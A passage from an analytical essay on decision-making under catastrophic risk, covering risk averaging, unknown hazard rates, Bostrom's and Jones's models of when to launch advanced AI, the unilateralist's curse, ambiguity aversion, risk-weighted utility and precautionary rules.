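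The essay then uses a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord devised for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. A computer picks one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the product low, and no high answer can offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half of the 5,000 results are below 3%. The headline figure of 1.6% is their geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the log odds and converting the average back into a probability.

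Averaging log odds gives the wrong answer for a single choice, as it did in the coin toss between two small chances of survival. Readers of the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, raised this objection, and one noticed that the essay's own results rule out the 1.6% figure, because they include a 7.6% chance that the risk is above 35%, which alone contributes about 2.7% to the average risk. The ordinary average of the simulated risks is about 9.7%, which is lower than 18.7% because the essay pooled the answers to each step as odds before multiplying them. If declining carried a 5% risk and the prizes were equal, using 9.7% instead of 1.6% would change the better choice from going ahead to declining.

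The comparison with aliens fails here because the figures being averaged in the AI case are already chances of catastrophe. Suppose God tossed a coin and made either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of finding none, so the average number is the wrong figure to use for the chance that there are any at all.

The geometric mean is better used to pool the forecasts of people who disagree. But the simulation combines one person's answer to one step with someone else's answer to the next, as if the two were unrelated. The essay describes its own method as "incredibly brittle" when they are related. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, each with an even chance of being 10% or 90% likely. The risk is 25% if the two probabilities are unrelated, but 41% if they are always both high or both low.

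A few extreme answers also lower the geometric mean substantially. It rose to about 7% when the author removed them at a reader's suggestion. The essay is right that people often reason badly about long chains of conditions, but it gives no good reason to replace the average risk with a lower figure when making a single choice.

### When the yearly danger is unknown

The spread does matter when a danger recurs. In the discussion, the essay's author imagines someone buying a house in an area where houses have a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that an electrician called Smith wired some of the houses badly. Smith's houses have a 50% chance of fire each year, and the rest have 1%. For the average to be 10%, Smith must have wired about 18% of the houses.

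The buyer's risk in the first year is still 10%, but the chance of at least one fire over five years is about 22%, compared with 41% if the risk were a steady 10% a year. The five-year chance is lower because the risk is concentrated in Smith's houses, which are a minority and nearly all burn within five years.

The same thing happens with an unknown hazard rate for human extinction. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, which averages 1.05%. We should calculate the chance of survival at each rate and then average the results, instead of averaging the rates first.

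| Years | Survival at 0.1% | Survival at 2% | Average of the two | Survival at 1.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 81.9% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 13.5% | 52.0% | 35.0% |
| 500 | 60.7% | 0.005% | 30.3% | 0.5% |

This is consistent with the rule about averages, because the rule applies to the probability of ruin, which isn't proportional to the yearly rate over a long period. At 2% a year, most of the century's risk of ruin builds up early, so doubling the rate to 4% would raise the total risk but come nowhere near doubling it.

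Surviving is also evidence that the rate is low. After a safe century in this example, the probability that the rate is 0.1% rises from 50% to 87%, and the average hazard falls from 1.05% to about 0.35% a year. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) cites the general result that a mixture of two constant failure rates has an overall rate that falls over time.

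The same mathematics applies in economics to valuing distant benefits when nobody knows the future interest rate. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, showed that we should average the discount factors, which give the present value of a future dollar, rather than the rates themselves. Over a long enough period, the scenario with the lowest rate accounts for nearly all of the average, because the discount factors in the other scenarios shrink to almost nothing, as survival at 2% does in the table.

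*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a similar result by Sozou for an animal that stores food without knowing how likely the food is to be lost. If the possible hazard rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance that the food survives for t years is 1/(1 + kt). If k is 1.05% a year, the chance is 49% after 100 years and about 9% after 1,000 years. If the hazard rate were known to be 1.05% a year, the chance after 1,000 years would be only 0.003%.

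Long-range forecasts of extinction are very sensitive to uncertainty about the yearly risk. The 0.1% yearly risk that *Extinction risk and longtermism* questions comes from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. If that rate were certain and constant, humanity would have less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. But if there were a 10% chance that the true rate was only 0.001%, humanity's chance of surviving that long would be at least 9%. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* reasons similarly from Weitzman's argument that a 50% chance of reaching a lasting safe state would give civilisation a very long life expectancy, but the mathematics can't establish that the chance is that high.

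When the hazard rate is unknown, declining can therefore be safer than the average rate suggests. Suppose a gamble has a one-off 55% risk of ruin and ends the danger for good if it succeeds. The average rate implies a 65% risk of ruin over the next century if we decline, so the gamble seems better. Averaging the chance of survival under each possible rate instead gives a 48% risk, so declining is better if only that century counts. Over 500 years the risk of declining rises to about 70%, and the gamble is better again.

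### Learning before choosing

The spread also matters when the chooser can learn more before acting. Suppose two plans for dealing with a danger depend on how hard a technical problem is, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard.

| | Risk if easy | Risk if hard | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Plan B | 5% | 99% | 52% |
| The better plan in each case | 5% | 90% | 47.5% |

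Someone who must choose now should take plan A. A perfect test would let them use plan B if the problem is easy and plan A if it is hard, cutting the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 47.5%. Because the chance of survival would rise from 50% to 52.5%, waiting for the test would be worthwhile as long as the wait had less than about a 4.8% chance of ending in catastrophe.

An imperfect test is worth less. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, the risk falls only to 48.9%. If it is right less than about 64% of the time, it is worth nothing here, because the chooser should take plan A even when the result is "easy".

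Large uncertainty doesn't guarantee that learning more is useful. If plan B's possible risks were 15% and 95%, plan A would be better in both cases, so even a perfect test wouldn't change the choice. The house buyer, by contrast, would want to know who did the wiring, because anyone with one of Smith's houses should sell it or rewire it, and the other owners don't need to.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* similarly argues for finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world. In a high-risk world, it might be worth giving up much of AI's economic benefit for safety, while in a low-risk world a much smaller sacrifice would be enough. That is a good reason for research, but the essay's survey can't show how much research would reveal. One commenter imagined two people who each put the risk at 50%. The first thinks the outcome depends on an unpredictable coin toss. The second thinks the problem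 is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. They give the same answer to the survey, but only the second has anything to learn from studying the problem. The spread in the essay comes from disagreement between people, so it doesn't measure how much the risk varies between the states of the world that research could tell apart.

### Bostrom's safety tests

Bostrom adds this kind of learning to his timing model. The version with testing starts when a system capable of superintelligence exists but nobody has launched it. The system's risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%.

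Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Researchers run a test each time this work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. If the risk is then r, the system fails with probability r and passes with probability 1 − r. The researchers update their beliefs using Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of each possible risk level by the chance of that test result at that risk level, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

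By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The tests are much better at detecting a terrible system than at separating two fairly safe ones. For example, a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80%.

About every 18 days, the chooser decides whether to launch or wait. Bostrom finds the best decision by working backwards from the end of the period, comparing the value of launching at each point with the value of waiting for more progress and results. The resulting policy makes the launch date depend on the evidence, so a series of passes leads to an early launch and repeated failures lead to a longer wait.

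In most of Bostrom's scenarios the average delay is short, and a system that started out fairly safe usually launches within a year or two. He compares this policy of testing with the best fixed pause for someone who has the same initial beliefs but no tests. Testing does better in every case, sometimes by allowing an earlier launch and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. The gains are small, partly, he says, because he assumes the tests are infrequent and insensitive.

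The model may also overstate what tests can show, because it treats each result as independent evidence. A system with a 50% chance of failing each test would pass five independent tests only about 3% of the time. If all five tests missed the same fault, it could pass them all half the time. Bostrom also points out that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

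### Small gaps between large estimates

Many arguments for a dangerous option depend on a modest difference between two high risks. Suppose the best estimates of the risk are 50% for going ahead and 60% for declining, each with a standard error of 15 percentage points. This means that about two thirds of such estimates fall within 15 points of the truth. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √2, or about 21 points. The ten-point gap is less than half of that, so there is only about a 68% chance that going ahead is safer.

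If the decision can't wait, going ahead is still the better choice because its average risk is lower. But there is a 32% chance that going ahead is actually riskier, which makes further investigation valuable. Learning both true risks before choosing would reduce the chance of ruin by about another four percentage points on average. Without better estimates, the average risks would have to differ by about 35 percentage points for someone to be 95% sure which option is safer.

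Errors that affect both estimates equally are less likely to change which option looks safer. If an analyst has misjudged how hard it is to control advanced AI, both estimates may be too high or both too low. The chance of ranking the two options correctly rises from 68% when the errors are independent to about 85% when their correlation is 0.8. It can therefore be easier to judge which option is safer than how safe either one is.

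The option with the lowest estimated risk also tends to be more dangerous than its estimate suggests. Suppose both true risks are 55% and the standard errors are again 15 points. The lower of the two estimates will average about 46.5%, even though each estimate is unbiased. This happens because the option that looks safest is often one whose risk was underestimated, and adding more options makes the problem worse.

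### The most optimistic actor

The unilateralist's curse is the same effect applied to people instead of options. Suppose five laboratories can each launch a system whose true risk is 60%. The break-even risk is 50%, so none of them should launch it. Each laboratory makes an independent estimate of the risk, with a standard error of 15 percentage points, and launches if its estimate is below 50%.

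Even if no laboratory is reckless or selfish, each has about a 25% chance of making that mistake, and the chance that at least one of the five does is about 77%. The lowest of the five estimates averages about 43%, so the laboratory that launches will probably think it has a comfortable margin. With ten laboratories, the chance that at least one launches is about 95%.

If the laboratories shared their estimates and launched only when the average of all five was below 50%, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall to about 7%. Without sharing, each laboratory would have to launch only when its own estimate was below about 36% to bring the chance of any launch back down to 25%. If only one laboratory wants to launch, and the others have similar information and want the same things, their restraint is evidence that its estimate is too low.

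The problem reverses when any one actor can block an action. If the true risk is 40% and all five laboratories must agree before any can launch, there is a 77% chance that at least one wrongly refuses. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason to pool judgements, and it favours caution only where one actor can go ahead alone.

### When no single probability seems justified

All these calculations assume that the chooser can assign a probability to each possibility, but sometimes the evidence seems too limited for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Elga in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. This evidence doesn't seem to determine an exact probability that the next item will be toothpaste.

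Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. The classic demonstration is Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and a correct bet on its color wins $100. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies that it is more likely.

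One way to represent such beliefs is with a range of probabilities. The chooser can then find each option's lowest expected utility within its range, and take the option with the highest minimum. Suppose the risk of going ahead is between 30% and 70%, and the risk of declining is known to be 60%. This rule favours declining, even if the best guess for going ahead is 50%, because the highest risk of going ahead is 70% and the risk of declining is only 60%.

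If the risk of declining is also ambiguous, anywhere from 40% to 80%, the same rule favours going ahead. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours declining only if people understand the dangers of declining better than those of going ahead, and they may wrongly assume that they do because declining is more familiar.

Judging options only by their worst case can be extremely pessimistic. Someone who follows this rule will choose a known 79% risk over one that could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. A milder rule averages the best estimate and the worst case, giving the best estimate more weight the more the chooser trusts it. In the example where declining carries a known 60% risk, going ahead is better under this rule if its best estimate of 50% gets more than half the weight.

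Other rules only narrow down the options. One rule permits any option that is best at one or more probabilities in the range. In the earlier choice between two plans, plan B is better if the chance that the problem is hard is below about 36%, and plan A is better above that. Someone who can say only that this chance is between 20% and 80% may choose either. A looser rule also permits a compromise that is never the best option, as long as no single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. These rules avoid false precision, but they often don't determine which option to choose.

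The encyclopedia describes two kinds of objection. Some philosophers doubt that it is rational to lack precise probabilities at all. Others object to the decision rules, either because they see no practical reason to avoid ambiguity or because the rules can have bad consequences, especially over a series of choices. Suppose one bet wins £15 if an event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't, while a second bet wins £15 if the event doesn't happen and loses £10 if it does. Taking both guarantees a profit of £5. But someone who thinks the event's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and who judges each bet separately by the least favourable probability in that range, will turn down both.

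Defenders can reply that the chooser should consider the two bets together. This solves the problem when both bets are offered at once, but it helps less when the second comes as a surprise.

Much of the appeal of ambiguity aversion may come from cases where it is possible to wait. The encyclopedia describes a person who can bet on a tennis match between players she knows to be evenly matched, or on one between players she knows nothing about. She gives each player a 50% chance in both matches, yet it seems sensible to bet only on the first. She has good reason to hold off on the second, because a little research could change her estimate a great deal and because whoever offers the bet may know more than she does. Neither reason applies to someone who must choose between two poorly understood dangers with no time for research and no opponent setting the odds.

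## How much a better outcome is worth

Even exact probabilities do not show how much a better prize is worth. In the earlier choice between A, with a 70% risk of ruin, and B, with a 40% risk, A was the better bet because its prize was worth three times as much. A prize of three times as much money would not have been enough, because an extra dollar is usually worth less to people the richer they are.

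Utility curvature is how quickly extra gains lose value as a person's wealth grows. It matters when the main attraction of the riskier option is greater wealth. If both options can lead only to the same prize or the same ruin, the less risky one is better whatever the curvature.

### How quickly extra gains lose value

Economists usually describe curvature with utility functions that have constant relative risk aversion, in which a single coefficient, γ, sets how strong the curvature is. Doubling someone's consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by two if γ is 1, by four if γ is 2 and by eight if γ is 3. The aversion is "constant" because a person feels the same about gambling a given share of their consumption however rich they are. Someone offered an even chance of doubling their consumption or keeping it as it is would accept a certain rise instead if it were at least 41% when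 γ is 1, 33% when γ is 2 or 26% when γ is 3.

The formula is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ is 1

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, and ū is a constant that sets how good life is compared with death, which has a utility of zero. When γ is more than 1, the second term is negative and approaches zero as c grows, so utility rises towards ū but never reaches it.

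Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, chooses ū to match the value that Americans put on their lives. A typical figure is $250,000 for a year of life, about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. This gives a year at today's consumption a utility of 6, whatever the curvature:

| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's average | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.50 | 6.38 |
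| 10 times | 8.30 | 6.90 | 6.50 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 7 | 6.5 |

When γ is 2, the first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to the value of a year of life, the second 0.25 and the third 0.125, so even endless doublings add only 1 in total. A year of unlimited wealth is therefore worth a sixth more than a year of ordinary life. When γ is 1, every doubling adds 0.69, so the total has no limit.

Suppose B's survivors consume today's average amount and A's survivors consume three times as much. With γ at 2, B's prize is worth 6 a year and A's is worth 6.67, so the break-even risk for A is 1 − 0.6 × 6/6.67, or 46%. A's 70% risk is therefore far too high, although it was below the break-even risk of 80% when A's prize was worth three times as much as B's.

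### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for the economic growth that advanced AI might bring. In the simpler of his two models, society can run the AI for as long as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Another year is worthwhile as long as the growth is worth more than the expected loss of life. At first, life is worth six years' consumption, so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain.

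Life becomes more valuable as people get richer, and society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With γ at 1, that happens only after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With γ at 2, it happens after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the risk of extinction were 2% a year, the cost would start at 12% of consumption, and society should never turn the AI on at any of these values of γ.

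The rule also leads to different choices for rich and poor people. With γ at 2, someone with half the average consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and would turn the AI on even at a 2% yearly danger. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 times their yearly consumption, and would refuse even at 1%.

The fuller model compares permanent adoption of AI with never adopting it. Adoption brings an immediate, one-off risk that everyone dies. The break-even risk is:

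1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

This is the earlier break-even formula with the alternative's risk of ruin set to zero. U is the total utility of everyone alive now and in the future, with later years counting for less. Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The discount rate d is 2% a year, which is the 1% death rate plus another 1% for impatience, after allowing for births.

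With γ at 2 and yearly growth of g, U per person works out as 7/d − 1/(d + g). Without AI, that is 350 − 25, or 325. If AI raises growth to 10% a year, it is 350 − 8.3, or about 341.7. The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. Jones's results for other cases are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
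|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 1 or less, society should accept any risk short of certain extinction for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses values above 1. Such values seem right, but using people's behavior with ordinary gambles and savings to infer how they would value a hundredfold rise in wealth is a large extrapolation.

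The ceiling on utility is even harder to measure. Nobody in 1700 could buy antibiotics at any price, so new products may raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. With γ at 2, if AI immediately raised the ceiling from 7 to 14, the break-even risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 53%. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), Jones cautions that the results are neither predictions nor recommendations.

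### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk much more than unlimited wealth does when γ is 2 or 3. Extra consumption can only raise a year's utility from 6 towards its ceiling, while an extra year of life adds a full year's utility. In the model, halving the death rate cuts the discount rate from 2% to 1.5% and raises U with AI from 341.7 to 458. The break-even risk is then 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

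Even if extra consumption were worthless, the limit on acceptable risk would still be 25%. The value of a constant stream of utility is inversely proportional to the discount rate, so cutting the rate from 2% to 1.5% makes the future a third more valuable, and a 25% chance of losing that future exactly cancels the gain.

Caring more about the distant future can raise the break-even risk above 90%. Jones lowers the impatience term from 1% to −0.45%, which can be negative because births add people faster than impatience discounts them. The total discount rate is then 0.55% at the present death rate and 0.05% if AI halves that rate, which makes the future about eleven times as valuable. For a society that also gets unlimited consumption, the break-even risk is 91% when γ is 2 or 3. If AI doesn't reduce deaths, lowering the impatience term instead reduces the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1%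 when γ is 2, because more of the value at stake belongs to later generations who would be rich anyway.

Much of that 91% comes from population growth. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. In another of his examples, the same number of people are born each year, nobody discounts the future, and AI doubles lifespans. The limit is then 50%, which is still high.

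The gains from longer life avoid diminishing returns only because the model assumes none for additional people or years of life. The blog post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* changes this assumption. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and brings unlimited consumption, the acceptable risk is 52% when total utility is proportional to population. It falls to 36% when the value of extra people rises only with the logarithm of population, and to 8% when returns diminish even faster.

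An individual might similarly value the thousandth year of life less than the tenth. Bostrom's 97% limit on the acceptable risk of death comes from comparing 40 more years with 1,400. If the value of a life is proportional to the square root of its length, the limit is 83%. If a life of L years is worth L/(L + 40), so that no life can be worth more than 1, and both lengths are certain, the limit is about 49%. Longer life is still a much stronger reason to gamble than greater wealth, but on some reasonable views it does not justify near-certain death.

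### What the alternative offers

Jones assumes that a society without AI faces no danger of extinction. If it instead faced an immediate 50% risk that successful AI would remove, the value of declining AI would halve from 325 to 162.5, with γ at 2 and 10% growth. The break-even risk would then rise from 4.9% to about 52%. If the danger remained whether or not society adopted AI, it would halve the value of both choices, and the break-even risk would stay at 4.9%.

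More generally, if AI removes a background risk s, the limit on acceptable risk from AI is 1 − 0.951 × (1 − s), which is never more than five percentage points above s. When the utility function is strongly curved, surviving with AI is worth little more than surviving without it, so the choice depends mainly on which option is likelier to avoid extinction. A society that expects only greater wealth from AI should therefore be very cautious if the alternative is safe, but it can rationally accept a 50% risk from AI if the alternative carries a 50% risk that AI would remove.

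A background hazard spread over time can also raise the limit. It works like a higher discount rate, because each year's utility counts only if people survive to enjoy it. If AI removed a hazard of 0.1% a year, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%. If AI removed a hazard of 1% a year, the limit would rise to about 38%.

The economy may also grow without AI, which Jones's simpler model leaves out. Houlden, in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds growth of 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ at 1.01, 10% growth while the AI is on and a yearly danger of 1%, this change reduces the best length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15. In another case, it means society should no longer run the AI at all.

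Houlden also considers a six-month pause that cuts the yearly danger from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause changes the value of the future by anything from a loss of about 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. It helps only when curvature is weak and either the future is lightly discounted or the pause cuts the danger to 0.9%. In the other cases, the loss from delayed growth outweighs the gain in safety.

In another calculation of the best length for a pause, pausing was seldom worthwhile. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had wrongly selected pauses that were better than slightly longer or shorter ones but not the best overall. With the code corrected, some pause is best in cases where the published table has none, so the original finding is not a good reason to reject a pause.

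### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use the same family of utility functions and reach a much more cautious result. They imagine a planner who can choose AI that takes over the main decisions in the economy and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. In their preferred case, with a coefficient of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% if the coefficient is 1, and about 0.001% if it is 2.

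The same planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a discount rate of 3%, everything after that date makes up only about 0.28% of the future's value, which is why the two results match. Someone who cares about people living in 200 years should reject that discount rate rather than be reassured by the delay.

The gap between 0.28% and Jones's limits comes mainly from the different values of life in the two models. Growiec and Prettner give life a utility of zero at the minimum consumption needed to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption, or about $17 million at American levels of consumption, compared with six years' consumption in Jones's model.

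Using Jones's value for a year of life and leaving everything else in their preferred case unchanged raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Jones's value has much better support, since it comes from the amounts policymakers already use to decide how much to spend on saving lives. It may still be too low when the risk is extinction, because Jones's planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of one person in ten.

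Growiec and Prettner also find that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid even low risks from AI. Their example has a 1% risk of immediate extinction and, if people survive, a 1% risk 50 years later. But it assumes that AI is coming anyway, so it compares risky AI with perfectly safe AI rather than with no AI. It also uses a coefficient of 1, at which the same planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction rather than go without AI.

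These results are consistent because this planner values a future with 30% yearly growth so highly that it would take a large gamble to reach that future and give up much of its consumption to protect it. To remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year. At 30% growth, this sets the path of consumption back by only about seven years.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about spending on safety without relying on such fast growth. It also takes the arrival of AI as given, uses a coefficient of 2, and at first counts only people already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

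How much society should spend on AI safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main example, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Safety work can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best amount averages above 8% of GDP, although it is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. The two models imply very different answers about when to build AI, but both imply that society should spend far more on making it safe.

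### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

A curved utility function is only one reason to avoid gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup than toss a coin for two cups or none. The first cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second has no value. The second would enjoy both cups equally, but cares more about being sure of one than about the chance of another. Ordinary expected utility theory represents both preferences with a curved utility function, although the drinkers have different reasons.

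The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility separates how much a person values an outcome from how they feel about risk. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If ruin is worth zero and the only other outcome is worth V, the option is worth r(p) × V, where p is the chance of escaping ruin. Setting r(p) = p gives ordinary expected utility. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², which gives a 50% chance a weight of 25%.

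A and B again have risks of 70% and 40% and prizes of 3 and 1, now measured in utility. Ordinary expected utility still favours A. With r(p) = p², A is worth 0.3² × 3 = 0.27 and B is worth 0.6² × 1 = 0.36, so the cautious person should choose B.

But caution can also favour going ahead. Suppose going ahead has a 60% risk of ruin and is worth 1 if ruin is avoided, while declining has an 80% risk and is worth 3 if ruin is avoided. Expected utility favours declining, by 0.6 to 0.4. With r(p) = p², going ahead is worth 0.16 and declining 0.12. When both options can end in the same ruin, this kind of caution favours the one more likely to avoid it, even if that option feels like a gamble.

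In Jones's model, with γ at 2 and 10% growth, this weighting cuts the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 2.5% if the alternative is safe. If the alternative has a 50% risk of extinction that AI would remove, the acceptable risk falls only from about 52% to 51%. So aversion to bad outcomes is a strong reason to decline a gamble for wealth when declining is safe, but it matters little when declining is about as dangerous as gambling.

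Buchak's theory can also fit choices that no ordinary utility function can. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under expected utility the preference should not change. The economist Maurice Allais described this pattern in 1953.

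For someone with such preferences, a danger shared by both options may no longer cancel out. Suppose r(p) is the average of p and p². Going ahead offers a 90% chance of a prize worth 1.15, and declining offers a certain prize worth 1. Declining is better, by 1 to 0.98. If both options also carry a 90% risk of ruin, the chances of success fall to 9% and 10%, and going ahead becomes better, by 0.056 to 0.055. The danger would still cancel out if r(p) were p², because multiplying both chances by the same factor also multiplies their squares by a common factor.

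This creates a problem when the shared danger comes first. Before facing it, the chooser would plan to go ahead if they survived. After surviving, they would prefer to decline, although they have learned nothing they had not planned for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this kind of inconsistency over time as the most widely discussed objection to theories like Buchak's. Another objection is that people who follow these theories may turn down free information. Both are serious for anyone planning a long response to a danger, but less so for someone facing a single choice.

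Giving bad outcomes extra weight can count against survival if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, points out that efforts to secure a long and happy future also raise the chance of a long and miserable one. Suppose extinction is worth zero, and survival brings a 65% chance of a future worth 10 and a 35% chance of one worth −10. The expected utility of survival is 3. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², the value of survival falls to −10 + 0.65² × 20, or −1.55, so extinction ranks higher.

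A related paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that decision theories of this kind sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. It leaves open whether to accept that conclusion, and predicts that many readers will instead reject the moral assumptions behind it.

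## Rules that forbid ruin, and what they say when no option is safe

Many people think that no benefit can justify an action that might end in ruin. They would replace expected value with a rule that limits or prohibits the risk of ruin. Such rules are easiest to follow when at least one option is safe. We can test them on the earlier choice, where going ahead carries a 60% risk of ruin and declining carries an 80% risk. The ruin and the prize are the same either way, so going ahead is clearly better.

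### A fixed ceiling

The simplest rule rejects any option whose risk of ruin is above a set ceiling. In the test case, a ceiling of 10% forbids both options, and a ceiling of 90% permits both without ranking them. Only a ceiling between 60% and 80% gives the right answer, and knowing to set it there requires comparing the two risks first.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a version by the philosopher Martin Peterson that excludes every option with any chance of an outcome worse than some fixed level. If every option could end in ruin, this version excludes them all.

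The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk of destroying the Earth. In 1942 his colleague Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might start a runaway reaction in the air's nitrogen. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. By Buck's account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly less.

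About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. Whether that was acceptable depends on what would have happened without the bomb. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which implies a ceiling of zero if he meant it literally. Germany surrendered two months before the first test in July 1945, which removed the alternative he feared, but a fixed ceiling would have stayed at three in a million.

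The story is doubtful. *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023) gives Compton's figure as one in three million, which is nine times lower. When a 1975 article repeated Buck's number, Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton never saw the calculations that settled the question.

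Bethe had been less categorical just after the war. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", and Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken". The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment Horgan published, suspects that Bethe later played down the worries of 1945. Wellerstein points to a 1946 report in which Teller and two colleagues found that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. But at the most dangerous temperature, the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain, which they found uncomfortably low given the uncertainties. No bomb they were considering could have come close to that temperature.

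The physicists were therefore arguing about a margin of safety. None of these accounts includes a calculation that produces odds of three in a million, and a risk that low would be hard to show because the calculation might be wrong. If one such calculation in 10,000 contained a serious error, and an error meant a 10% chance of ignition, the risk from errors alone would be ten in a million.

### Maximin and its relatives

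Maximin picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. It uses no probabilities, unlike the earlier rule that compared the lowest expected utilities. In the test case both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives a tie. Breaking the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes would be worse than leaving it, because each option has only two outcomes and the chooser would take whichever had the larger prize, even if it carried a 99% risk of ruin and the other carried 1%.

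Maximin ranks the options when one kind of ruin is worse than the other, but it can rank them badly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sven Ove Hansson's example of a lake that seems to be dying. Its managers can add iron acetate or do nothing. Scientists disagree about whether the lake needs the treatment to survive, will recover without it, or will die either way. The death of the lake has a value of −12, and the treatment's harm to animals that drink the water has a value of −5.

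The worst result of treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, valued at −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Under maximin, the managers should therefore do nothing, even if they are 99% sure that treatment would save the lake. By expected value, they should treat the lake if the chance of saving it is above about 42%.

Minimax regret compares each option with what would have been best in hindsight, and picks the one whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. Treatment falls short by at most 5 and doing nothing by up to 7, so the rule favours treatment. It would do so even if treatment were 99% likely to be useless. In the test case, the rule gives a tie if each option might succeed where the other would fail.

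### Precautionary principles

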